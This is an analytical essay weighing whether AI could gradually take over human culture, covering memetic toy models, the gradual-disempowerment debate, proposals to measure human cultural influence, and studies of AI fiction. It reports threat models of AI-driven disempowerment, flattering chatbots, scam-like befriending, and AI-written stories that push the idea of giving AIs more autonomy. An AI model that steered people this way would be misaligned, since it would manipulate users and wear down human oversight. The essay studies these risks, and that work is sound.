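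The 25% figure depends on how strongly people resist. If h is the multiplier for people and k the multiplier for machines, the threshold is (1 − h)/(k − h). If people strongly dislike the idea and h is 0.5, machines have to do 62.5% of the passing on before it spreads. If people barely mind it and h is 0.98, about 6% is enough. So if people gradually learned from their culture not to mind, the threshold would fall even if the machines' share never changed.

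The model's most important assumption is that k stays at 1.3 whatever people want. But developers adjust their systems in response to complaints, and customers can leave. If that pressure cut k to 1.05, the threshold would rise to 67%, and if it cut k below 1, the idea would die out at any machine share. Most of the dispute is about whether people will keep that much control over k.

The model also counts a believer and a chatbot as equal carriers, although an idea that circulates only among machines may not hurt anybody. And it assumes that people either copy an idea or drop it. *An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) criticizes selection models of culture for treating people as passive imitators in this way, when in fact people rework ideas by thinking about them. Someone who hears a harmful idea may pass on a milder version, or a worse one.

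### Readers, customers and the off switch

Tom Davidson calls the point about human hosts a "great point" in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, but doubts the conclusion. Davidson argues that AI may supply most of what people read and watch, but people will control demand as long as they have the money. This pressure would also affect the culture that AIs make for each other, because people would rather deal with AI systems that are good for them. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are flourishing instead.

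In the toy model, this means people control k. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise observes that people select among the machines that select among ideas. *Technohybridism* (2026), which is about language change, treats machine-made wording as new material that people and institutions still accept or reject. Farrell and colleagues argued in 2025 that large AI models are less like agents than like markets, bureaucracies or the printing press, because they summarise and reorganise what people have already made. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because markets and bureaucracies often produce results nobody wanted.

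*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people filtered the strategies that machines introduced. It used 30 small populations, each with five generations of eight members who could learn from those before them. In half of the populations, three members of the first generation were machines. The machines' strategies outlived them when people would rarely have found those strategies alone but could easily learn them and pass them on. A strategy that people can't learn would disappear with the machines or leave people relying on them. But the machines took part only in the first generation, so a strategy had to suit people to last. Outside the laboratory, the machines stay and can go on using strategies that no person understands.

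Kulveit answered Davidson in the discussion under *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, calling the idea that money protects people from memes "empirically extremely wrong". Culture helps set people's goals, so it influences how they spend their money. Kulveit's example is the philosopher William MacAskill, who isn't superhumanly persuasive but helped build a set of ideas that led many people to give up wealth and careers for unselfish goals. Kulveit expects advanced AI to be at least as good at building such ideas. Votes don't protect people either, because the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle.

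When another reader asked for concrete ways this could go wrong, Kulveit suggested that people might come to see AIs as their rightful successors and give them resources. People might also plug themselves into machines that produce constant pleasure and stop caring about anything else. Or AI-mediated culture might keep restricting people's freedom in the name of preventing harm. In all of these cases, people would still have the money and the votes but would use them to give up control of the future.

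Davidson's point about copying works best for harm that appears quickly in particular people. If a man hands his savings to an AI guru, his neighbours can see what happens and avoid doing the same. When harm is slow or everyone shares it, there is nobody better off to copy. If AI companions made friendships a little weaker every year across a whole country, people might take the result for normal life. Switching off is also harder when it depends on what others do. A teenager who leaves an AI-run network that all her friends use loses touch with them, so they may all stay even if every one of them would rather leave, just as Ana and Ben each stay on the shore because the other does.

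Other readers asked why ideas that evolved among AIs would harm people rather than leave them unaffected. A belief that spreads well among machines may mean nothing to people, much as most animal viruses can't infect them. Kulveit partly anticipates this objection, predicting that the successful variants will be those that convince people to devote resources to spreading them. But then some of the old limit still applies. An idea that spreads by getting people to pay for data centres does worse if it bankrupts them, so it has to leave them fairly prosperous while it relies on their money. The limit would disappear completely only if AIs could get their own chips and electricity, which depends on who controls the economy.

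Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the threat and found it more convincing than expected. In that version, customers prefer AIs that flatter them, companies sell what customers prefer, and people treat anyone who warns them as an enemy. Davidson still guesses that all humans losing power, if AIs reliably do what people intend, is about ten times less likely than either a few people seizing extreme power or a catastrophe caused by AIs that don't do what people intend. Davidson adds that the process would be gradual, so people would have time to study it and respond.

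### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. In Kulveit and colleagues' paper, for example, AI spreads, human influence shrinks, and the public mostly looks on. Jedlička thinks people would respond, perhaps violently. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI.

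Jedlička gives several reasons to expect more of this. An AI that constantly advises and corrects people could provoke what psychologists call "reactance", the urge to win back a freedom that they feel someone is taking away. Other people will become attached to their AIs and defend them, so a society might split into hostile camps. Jedlička also doubts that everyone would slide into the same condition together, because countries govern AI differently. The European Union regulates it more strictly than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls both the technology and public debate about it.

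The reaction could even come before the technology. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's expectations about very powerful AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A frightening forecast could then lead to laws and protests that stop it from coming true.

This is a good objection to any scenario in which nobody resists, but it is stronger for jobs than for culture. The textile workers knew exactly what they were losing, because they could count their wages. Sahoo argues that cultural loss is hard to notice, because people judge a culture by values they learned from it, and a change in those values feels like a change of mind. Kulveit expects the process to feel fine to the people living through it, in a culture that treats handing the future to AI as moral progress. The machine-breakers are also a mixed precedent, since Jedlička concedes that their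 direct impact was often short-lived, and the looms remained in use.

Differences between countries may be the best answer to Sahoo. If one country restricts AI companions and its neighbour doesn't, people in each can see how the others live and notice harms they couldn't see at home. But the difference has to last, and AI-made culture crosses borders easily.

Resistance might also stop a harmful idea from spreading without getting rid of it. Suppose that in the toy model people cut back the machines' share as the idea becomes more common. The idea stops spreading when the share falls to 25%, but it doesn't become less common unless they cut further, and they may not bother once they are less alarmed. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but Jedlička warns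 that this doesn't guarantee they will again, because AI may be better than people at thinking.

### Measuring the human share

Because people may not notice what they are losing, Sahoo wants governments to measure it before it is gone. The proposed Cultural Human Influence Index combines four scores for each country. They cover how much of the most widely consumed culture people make, how much of the choosing and recommending they do, how much of their cultural life they share with other people rather than with AI, and how varied AI's output is compared with human culture. The index is a weighted average:

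index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

Citizens' assemblies would help set the weights, which add up to 1. Their members would be drawn by lot, with places guaranteed for minority cultures. The assemblies could also issue binding rules, and a new class of cultural AI would need permission before release.

Because the index is an average, a gain in one score can hide a serious loss in another. With equal weights, a country that scores 60, 20, 70 and 50 has an index of 50. If people completely stopped choosing what others see, the second score would fall to 0, but the index would still be 50 if the first score rose to 80. Sahoo guards against this by having regulators step in when any score falls by more than a set number of points within 12 months. But that rule is better suited to sudden losses than gradual ones. If the limit were five points, a score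 that fell by four points every year would lose 40 in a decade without triggering a review. Comparing each score with a fixed starting year would catch gradual losses, and Sahoo already proposes a minimum level for diversity.

It is harder to measure whether people could still change course. A newspaper whose AI writes every article would score low on human production even if an editor could switch the AI off, while a newspaper whose human reporters write whatever an AI tells them to would score high.

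## The argument that audiences and institutions will hold

An index of human influence is worth building only if people are in danger of losing that influence, and many social scientists doubt they are. They argue that people are hard to fool and have little attention to spare, that rewards and penalties hold institutions together, and that societies take decades to absorb a new technology. Each of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

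### Listeners who check what they hear

The psychologist Mercier (2020) argues in *Not Born Yesterday*, a book about whom people trust, that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers. He reasons from evolution that if people believed whatever others told them, speakers would lie whenever it benefited them, and listeners would soon do better to ignore everybody. The result would be the "prompt collapse of human communication and cooperation" (quoted in strategy+business, *The evolution of trust*). Since people still find it worthwhile to listen to each other, they must have some way of sorting good messages from bad ones.

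Psychologists use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental habits by which people check a message and its source before believing it. People consider whether the message fits what they already know, whether there is a good argument for it, and whether the source has been reliable before. Mercier prefers the term "open vigilance", because the same habits let people accept useful messages quickly. *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), Simon and Altay's review of fears about AI and elections, gives the example of Queen Elizabeth II's death. People soon believed the news because they trusted journalists on such matters and the journalists all agreed.

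Simon and Altay cite a review of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false and err more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. Repetition makes a claim more believable in the laboratory, but the effect depends on who repeats it. When Donald Trump repeated false statements, Republicans believed them more and Democrats believed them less. People also stop following their own party when it goes too strongly against their interests, and experiments with campaign advertising usually find effects close to zero.

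People do accept false confessions, spread wild rumours and buy quack medicine. Mercier explains these mistakes as bugs in mechanisms that otherwise work well. Some false beliefs also do the believer very little harm. Someone can enjoy believing in Sasquatch, the giant ape-man of North American legend, without ever making a decision that depends on it. People often accept stories uncritically for the same reason, but they rarely act on them.

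*Book Review*, a critical review on the site Traditions of Conflict, accepts that people are discerning but not that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. The evolutionary argument only requires that listening to others benefits people on average, so people can be vigilant and still be deceived often.

A bigger difficulty is that AI could pass the checks by being reliable. Simon and Altay report that in a 2024 survey only 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news and only 7% used it for news, but they expect trust to grow as the models become more accurate. An assistant might give a woman good advice about her taxes, her rash and her boiler for three years. By Mercier's own standards, she would then have reason to trust it. If its owner started slanting its answers about an election, her vigilance might not help her much, because the assistant would have an excellent record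 and she would have no easy way to notice the change.

Vigilance also protects people's beliefs about the world better than their beliefs about each other. People tend to think that others are much easier to influence than they are themselves, a tendency called the third-person effect. Simon and Altay suggest that it explains why fears about AI are so widespread. But in a coordination problem, the mistake itself does damage. Suppose a rumour goes round Ana and Ben's village that nobody bothers with the jetty any more. Ana doesn't believe it, but she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that Ben does and will stay on the shore. Her estimate of the chance that he will turn up falls from 90% to 60%, below the 75% she needs, so she stays on the shore. Ben reasons the same way about her, so neither goes to the jetty, even though neither believes the rumour.

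### Attention is scarcer than text

The economist Pierre Lemieux replied to Harari's *Economist* essay within days on the website Econlib. He shared the worry that people might not learn to recognize machine-made propaganda in time, but thought Harari's remedy was worse, because a state that controlled AI could use it against disobedient citizens. A reader called MarkW was less worried, writing that millions of people already produce political content every day for free. When Lemieux imagined 100 million bots arguing online for QAnon, MarkW answered that "Attention is scarce, not text" and asked where anyone would read their posts.

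*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) builds on this to argue that demand, rather than supply, limits how many false stories people read. False stories are already plentiful online and, unlike good journalism, are rarely behind a paywall, yet the average internet user sees very few. A small group of very active people read most of them, and these people differ from other users in their low trust in institutions or strong partisanship rather than better access. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries. If demand sets the limit, a million more false stories written by AI would mostly go unread.

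Better fakes may not change much either. Photoshop has long let people make convincing fake pictures, but fact-checkers still spend more time on real pictures that somebody has cropped or taken out of context. These crude fakes are enough for people who already want to believe the story. Simon and Altay add that a shaky phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a beautiful one from an unknown account, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it.

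AI can also improve reliable news. Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that it would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable news before misinformation gained more readers than reliable news did. The multiples are this high because people see little misinformation. Suppose one in every 100 news items that people read is misleading. If the other 99 become 1% more appealing, people read about one more reliable item. To match that gain, the misleading item would have to double its audience, an increase of 100%. If five in 100 are misleading, each needs an increase of about 19%.

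Two of the three researchers have since changed part of this argument. In 2025 Simon and Altay assumed that AI would help producers of misinformation more than reliable publishers, because newspapers have a reputation to lose and so adopt AI cautiously. They still expected little effect on elections, but now because the success of misinformation had never depended on its quality. They also took relationships with AI more seriously, listing them among six main worries. In a 2023 footnote, the three researchers had called it "entirely speculative" that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them falsehoods.

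Scammers were already showing how such a relationship might work. In a comment on Lemieux's article, a reader called Dylan described playing along with a "wrong number" text scam, in which a stranger chats for weeks or months to build trust before asking for money. The scam takes a lot of human labour, which limits it. A chatbot could do the same work with thousands of people at once and remember everything each of them had said. MarkW asked how a bot would get his attention, since he doesn't answer calls from unknown numbers. The question is fair for bots that approach strangers, but most people who talk to a chatbot start the conversation themselves.

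The supply-and-demand argument is therefore strongest for content that has to compete for attention, such as fake news sites and bot accounts. It applies much less to an assistant that people already consult, which has their attention and can affect which other sources they see. The argument also concerns false claims, but a story can change what people value without containing any. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) still predicts that most people will read little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will be hard to produce. But it makes an exception for governments that control how developers build AI, since they could put their preferred narratives into the technology. Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on evidence from rich democracies with competitive media and did not rule out larger harms elsewhere.

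### A penalty at the jetty

Even a story that people hear and believe may not change what they do. Simon and Altay point out that campaigns urging people to stop smoking achieve little compared with raising the price of cigarettes. On this view, institutions survive hostile stories because people have practical reasons to keep following the rules, whatever they think of them.

Ana and Ben's game shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the village now imposes a fine of 2 on anyone who fishes alone. Fishing from the shore then earns 1 instead of 3.

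| Ana's earnings with the fine | Ben cooperates | Ben acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| Ana acts alone | 1 | 1 |

Ana now does better at the jetty if 4p > 1, so she goes if she thinks the chance that Ben will come is above 25%. Before the fine, it had to be above 75%. A rumour that lowered her estimate from 90% to 60% used to keep her at home. Now she still goes, because cooperating is worth 2.4 to her and staying is worth 1. To stop her, a hostile story would have to lower her estimate by more than 65 points, instead of 15. Habit adds further protection. If Ana walks to the jetty every morning without thinking, the rumour first has to make her reconsider.

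But the fine works only if Ana expects the village to collect it. If she thinks the chance of that is q, acting alone is worth 3 − 2q to her, and she will cooperate only if she thinks the chance that Ben will too is at least (3 − 2q)/4.

| Chance that the village collects the fine | Estimate of Ben that Ana needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 0% | 75% |

A clever enemy of the village would therefore attack confidence in the fine as well as Ben's reputation. If one story lowers Ana's estimate of Ben to 60% and another convinces her that the fine-collectors have mostly given up, so that q is 20%, cooperating is worth 2.4 and staying at home is worth 2.6, so she stays at home. The collectors have the same problem, since each may stop collecting if they expect the others to stop.

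Something like this has already happened to a real bureaucracy, through a story about AI. According to *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by the political scientist Farrell and the statistician Shalizi, the Trump administration's cuts to the federal government were partly inspired by hopes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Shortly after the 2024 election, one of them asked a person close to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. The cuts had many causes, but people with the power to dismantle an institution seem to have found the story useful, and they didn't need to convince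 the public of it.

Farrell and Shalizi don't think AI can replace officials in the way some people imagine. Much of an official's work is choosing between goals that can't be measured on the same scale. During the Depression, for example, the US agency that ran public works had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. No calculation could settle how much of one goal to give up for the other, so somebody had to decide. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan, reportedly expects AI to do far more. They quote him as calling AI a "giant acid vat" that dissolves the institutions between citizens and power, and as predicting "AI as governments". Even if Farrell and Shalizi are right that AI would do officials' work badly, a government might still use it for that work.

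Farrell and Shalizi also doubt Harari's 2018 argument that AI could strengthen dictatorships. They reply that nobody really knows. People in a repressive state hide their opposition, so the police have little data from which an AI could learn to predict unrest. Chinese provincial officials already manipulate economic statistics to look good to their superiors, and they could do the same to the documents that an AI reads. By 2024, Harari had changed his emphasis and was warning dictators that AI might manipulate them.

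The fine also protects whatever arrangement is already in place, good or bad. Suppose an AI took over running the jetty and kept part of the catch, so that going out together earned Ana and Ben 3 each instead of 4. If the fine remained, Ana would keep turning up as long as she thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that Ben would, even if both of them wanted the village to return to the old terms. Strong incentives are good protection against propaganda from outside, but they could make the result harder to undo if banks and governments hand their decisions to AI, as in Harari's later scenario.

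### How fast AI spreads

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that societies will have time to prevent much of this. They published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025 and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that September. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society through the same slow steps as other powerful technologies, and they think people can intervene at each step. The word is slightly misleading, since they compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects.

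Researchers develop a capability, companies build it into products, individuals learn to use them, and finally organisations, laws and customs change around them. In his slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects this to take decades. A smarter model speeds up the first step but not the last. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although better equipment exists and the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

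Narayanan and Kapoor say people often mistake deployment for diffusion. A company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but that doesn't mean they will use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included software that types up their dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

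The figure for thinking models also supports the opposite conclusion. Their use rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to them automatically. Users didn't have to learn anything, because the company had made the choice for them. Diffusion is slow when people have to change their habits, but they wouldn't have to if a popular chatbot changed the stories or opinions it offers.

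Culture may skip the slow steps in other ways. A hospital that wants AI to diagnose patients has to rewrite its procedures, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, whereas a lonely teenager who wants an AI companion needs only a phone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the spread of AI companions, and the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users' mental health, surprised most observers. In May 2026 they wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that people who want to misuse AI don't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Their answer to such risks is what they call resilience, meaning many separate defences throughout society. Institutions still have to use the time that slow diffusion gives them, and Narayanan and Kapoor complained that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience and that the American federal government has become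 sclerotic.

The original essay also makes a prediction relevant to storytelling, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that there is no reason evolution would have brought human abilities close to the highest possible level. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, so people who use AI will improve too. Even if they are right, AI could still have large effects. Skilled human persuaders are scarce and expensive, and a machine that only equalled them could talk to everyone at once. A company could also influence culture by offering people something they enjoy, without persuading them to act against their interests.

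*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but says this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* asks how the label fits a future that Narayanan himself forecast in an interview, in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. Showing that AI spreads slowly answers people who expect a sudden takeover, but not Kulveit and colleagues, who fear gradual change. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis could be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

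### Libraries, markets and minds

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also compare AI with older inventions. They argue that a language model resembles a library in that it lets people use what other people have written, though in a new way. Someone who asks a chatbot to help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and on the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers. The paper is often misread as saying that AI won't change much.

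It also resembles a market. A baker can learn from a price that flour has become scarce without learning anything about the weather or the war that caused it. Bureaucracies similarly reduce a country to a few statistics. These summaries let millions of strangers coordinate, but they leave things out, sometimes disastrously. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks watched a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market. Language models likewise summarise a huge body of text and tend to be least accurate about whatever is rare in it.

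Farrell and colleagues expect "wider and more profound cultural consequences" from this, and say the comparison with print and markets makes AI's potential impact larger. But they reject the idea that a language model is an independent agent with its own aims. They therefore disagree with Harari more about his fourth premise, that AI can decide and invent for itself, than about whether AI could transform culture.

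The dispute over agents has changed since they wrote. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, criticised Google for saying that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, because the prompt ran to thousands of lines. But they also wrote that there was growing evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help. A system can act on its own for days without having goals in the way a person does, so the philosophical point may still hold. But it is less reassuring in practice than it was, because an institution can hand decisions to such a system whether or not it has goals of that kind.

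Farrell and Shalizi's 2026 paper describes how a model could influence a large organisation without being an agent. Organisations depend on rituals and statements of shared purpose, which language models are very good at writing. A model could also become an "ideological oracle" that applies official doctrine to cases its authors never considered, such as what the Chinese government's economic strategy means for makers of ball bearings. If everyone consulted the same oracle and got the same answer, it would help them coordinate. But a model's answer may change with the wording of the question, so two officials could come away with different ideas of what the leadership wants.

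### Alarms about earlier media

Sceptics also point out that people have predicted this kind of disaster before. On 30 October 1938 Orson Welles broadcast a radio version of *The War of the Worlds* as news bulletins about a Martian invasion, and newspapers reported panic across the United States. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that there was hardly any. A ratings service phoned 5,000 households that evening, and only about 2% said they were listening to Welles. Some listeners were frightened, but newspapers were losing advertisers to radio and had a motive to make radio look dangerous.

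The psychologist Amy Orben calls the wider pattern the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". A new technology becomes popular, parents and politicians worry about it, and researchers start studying it almost from scratch. Before they have good answers, another technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead. Simon and Altay think the alarm about AI and elections is the latest example.

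If people raised alarms about radio, television and video games whether or not there was much danger, then another alarm is weak evidence of danger. But this record doesn't show that there is no danger, and it matters less if AI differs in kind from earlier media, since a radio could not answer its listeners, remember what they had said or approve their loans.

Finding more false alarms about radio and television can't settle whether AI is like them. To use invented numbers, suppose someone thinks the chance of a cultural takeover is 2% if AI is like radio and television and 30% if it isn't, and thinks the two cases equally likely. The overall chance is then 16%. If historians found enough further false alarms to halve the first figure to 1%, the overall chance would fall only to 15.5%.

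The word "panic" also doesn't fit every earlier worry. Farrell and colleagues call the worries about print, markets and bureaucracies "justified", and note that societies eventually developed libel laws, peer review, deposit insurance and financial regulators to limit the damage. People had to campaign for these protections and keep revising them, and they often did so because they were alarmed.

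## Whether AI already tells stories better than people

Harari's third premise is that AI is becoming better at language than people. Most of his critics argue about what would follow from this rather than whether it is true. Experimenters can test the premise for short passages by giving readers a human text and a machine text on the same subject, without saying which is which, and asking them to choose the better one.

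### Fifty authors in 450 words

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from top American creative-writing programmes with the AI models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood, Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Writers and models got the same instructions, with 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what should happen in the new passage. The writers earned $75 a passage and had no time limit.

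Two groups of readers then compared the passages in pairs, without knowing which was which. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college graduates in the United States and Britain. For some pairs, readers chose the better-written passage. For others, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style.

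The researchers also tested fine-tuned models, which are models trained further on a narrow set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o summarise each one. Then they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's prose, leaving out the passages that the models would later have to imitate.

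The paper gives its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the AI passage in 74% of pairs, its odds of winning are 74 to 26, or about 2.8, and the human passage's odds are 26 to 74, or about 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8, although the AI passage wins just under three times as often. A ratio of 1 is a tie, and anything below 1 favours the human writers. The table's percentages for prompted AI are calculated from the odds ratios in the same way.

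| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI: share of choices | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI: share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

With ordinary prompting, experts clearly preferred the human writers, while general readers saw no difference in style and thought the AI wrote slightly better. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI. The experts' preference on quality was the narrowest, at between about 52% and 63% given the margin of error.

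The general readers' 70% is less reliable than it looks, because they hardly agreed with each other about which passages were better. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on quality was 0.12 after the AI was fine-tuned, compared with 0.67 for the experts. They leaned towards the AI on average, but one reader's choice did little to predict another's.

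### Why the experts changed sides

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reported that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases under ordinary prompting, and AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. The larger paper reported 73% and 58% from the same experiment, with the same 28 writers as judges. The higher figures count the majority verdict of three experts on each pair, which widens a lead. If each expert independently has a 73% chance of choosing the human passage, a majority of three will choose it about 82% of the time.

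The companion study is more useful for its account of why readers chose as they did. General readers praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. Experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery, and syntax. Prompted AI tends to produce smooth, clear prose full of stock phrases, which would please general readers but irritate experts.

The larger paper supports this explanation. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages and none of the human ones. Experts were less likely to choose prompted passages that scored as more machine-like, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned passages, and for those the link largely disappeared. Fine-tuning seems to have removed the habits the experts disliked.

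Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the writers in the study would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. But the $81 pays only for raw text, which somebody would still have to shape into a book.

The comparison favoured the AI. The human writers were imitating another author's voice on request, and nobody compared the AI with Atwood herself, because readers might have recognised her work or looked it up. Fine-tuning also used about 583 times as much text as the prompts did, although the writers may have read some of the books for pleasure. The fine-tuned result rests on only 30 AI passages, one per author, each compared with three human-written ones.

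But all three models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the results are probably closer to a minimum for what AI can do with a short passage than to its level in late 2026. Similar evidence comes from a much larger but less rigorous test, a blind *New York Times* quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

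### Beyond a single page

In the main study, a summary supplied the characters and events, so neither the human writers nor the AI had to invent a story. The study tested how well each could put someone else's scene into words. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that passages this short may not reflect plot, character development or structure.

Asano and Bastos came a little closer to testing invention in *How Creative is AI writing?* (2026). They took the first halves of 25 Japanese stories and gave each one four endings: one by the story's author, one by ChatGPT-4 working from the first half alone, one by ChatGPT-4 with detailed instructions as well, and one written by AI and edited by the author. Fifty-eight people with backgrounds in creative writing ranked the endings without knowing where they came from.

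The edited endings ranked highest on average, followed by the authors' own, then those from detailed instructions, and finally those ChatGPT-4 wrote without guidance. The differences were small compared with the variation in rankings within each type, though the gap between highest and lowest was statistically significant. Readers also considered the edited endings the least original. Asano and Bastos conclude that AI makes fiction more even in quality rather than much better, which would help a weak writer more than a strong one.

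Even a perfect test of whole novels wouldn't measure much of what makes stories influential. A book becomes a classic over decades, partly because teachers assign it and readers want to discuss it with others who have read it. Stories that start movements may not need good prose, as the anonymous posts that started QAnon suggest.

### A contest for AI fiction

In 2026, the company Hyperstition ran a contest to test whether people could get good complete stories out of AI. It called the contest "Unslop", after "slop", the common term for careless machine-made content. Hyperstition had already released 5,000 AI-written novels in which the AI is a friendly companion, hoping that future models would train on them and learn to behave the same way. rhorst says in *Machining Friction* that the novels are not exactly page-turners, so by then producing a novel-length text was much easier than making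 it worth reading.

In The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a critic who had just started reading the results called the work "not slop, but it's also not especially good", and said much human fiction is no better. At the start of the winning story, somebody received a medal for preserving feelings, went home, lay down in the dark and "ate the day". ChatGPT rated the work very highly, which the critic took as a sign that AI will have its own taste. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist involved in the contest, did not regret the time spent on the best entries and thought careful editing could make them worth rereading.

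Gwern was more struck that many of the stories could be read as allegories about AI, usually about how powerless AIs are and why people ought to give them more autonomy. Most judges hadn't noticed this while reading the semi-finalists, according to comments quoted by the Hacker News user networked in *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*. The prompts had asked for very different things, including urban horror, martial-arts comedy and fairy tales. Gwern suspects that chatbots have slight biases towards certain subjects, which add up over many words and revisions and steer the story towards those subjects.

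If Gwern is right, the finding matters more to the takeover debate than the quality of the prose, because different people asking for different stories would have spread a similar political message without meaning to, and experienced readers would have missed it. But readers who look for allegories tend to find them, and The Common Reader points out that human writers often write about writing. Nobody measured whether the stories changed the judges' opinions about AI, and how similar AI stories are in general is a separate question. The contest also can't show that AI writes better than people, because all the entries were AI fiction.

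### The Commonwealth prize dispute

In May 2026 AI briefly seemed to have passed a much harder test. The literary magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which had attracted 7,806 entries. The Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the 61-year-old Trinidadian Jamir Nazir, is about a poor farmer who plots to murder his wife. On 18 May the writer Nabeel Qureshi posted that a ChatGPT-generated story had won. Qureshi pointed to sentences of the form "Not X, not Y, but Z" and to things that "hum". Another user ran the story through Pangram, which flagged it as 100% AI-generated, according to Pangram's *ai is writing prize winning fiction* (2026). The next day the literary site Literary Hub ran *A prize-winning story published in Granta was (very likely) written by AI* (2026).

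The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, investigated for a month. Its director-general, Farook, wrote in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that it had not used AI detectors because they can't provide conclusive evidence and because it was concerned about the writers' ownership and consent. Instead it interviewed all five regional winners about how they worked and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. On 22 June it announced that it was satisfied the winners had not used AI to write their stories. On 30 June it named Nazir the overall winner. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), Nazir said the story grew out of childhood memories and went through six or seven drafts, and that he often dictated it into his phone.

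*Granta* had ended its partnership with the prize on 19 June. During the initial scandal, its publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said that "perhaps we never will know" whether AI had written the story (UnHerd, 2026). The Foundation stood by its decision but postponed the opening of the 2027 prize until January to review the rules.

The two sides relied on different kinds of evidence, and neither is conclusive. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English. That would be a serious problem for a prize that draws entries from across the Commonwealth. But somebody ran every regional winner since 2012 through Pangram, and a researcher at the company told Scroll.in that no story from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written. Those earlier winners came from the same regions, so a general bias against their English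 doesn't easily explain the result. Still, a low rate of false alarms across many stories can't show how one person wrote one story. Unlike Nazir's accusers, the Foundation had looked at his working documents.

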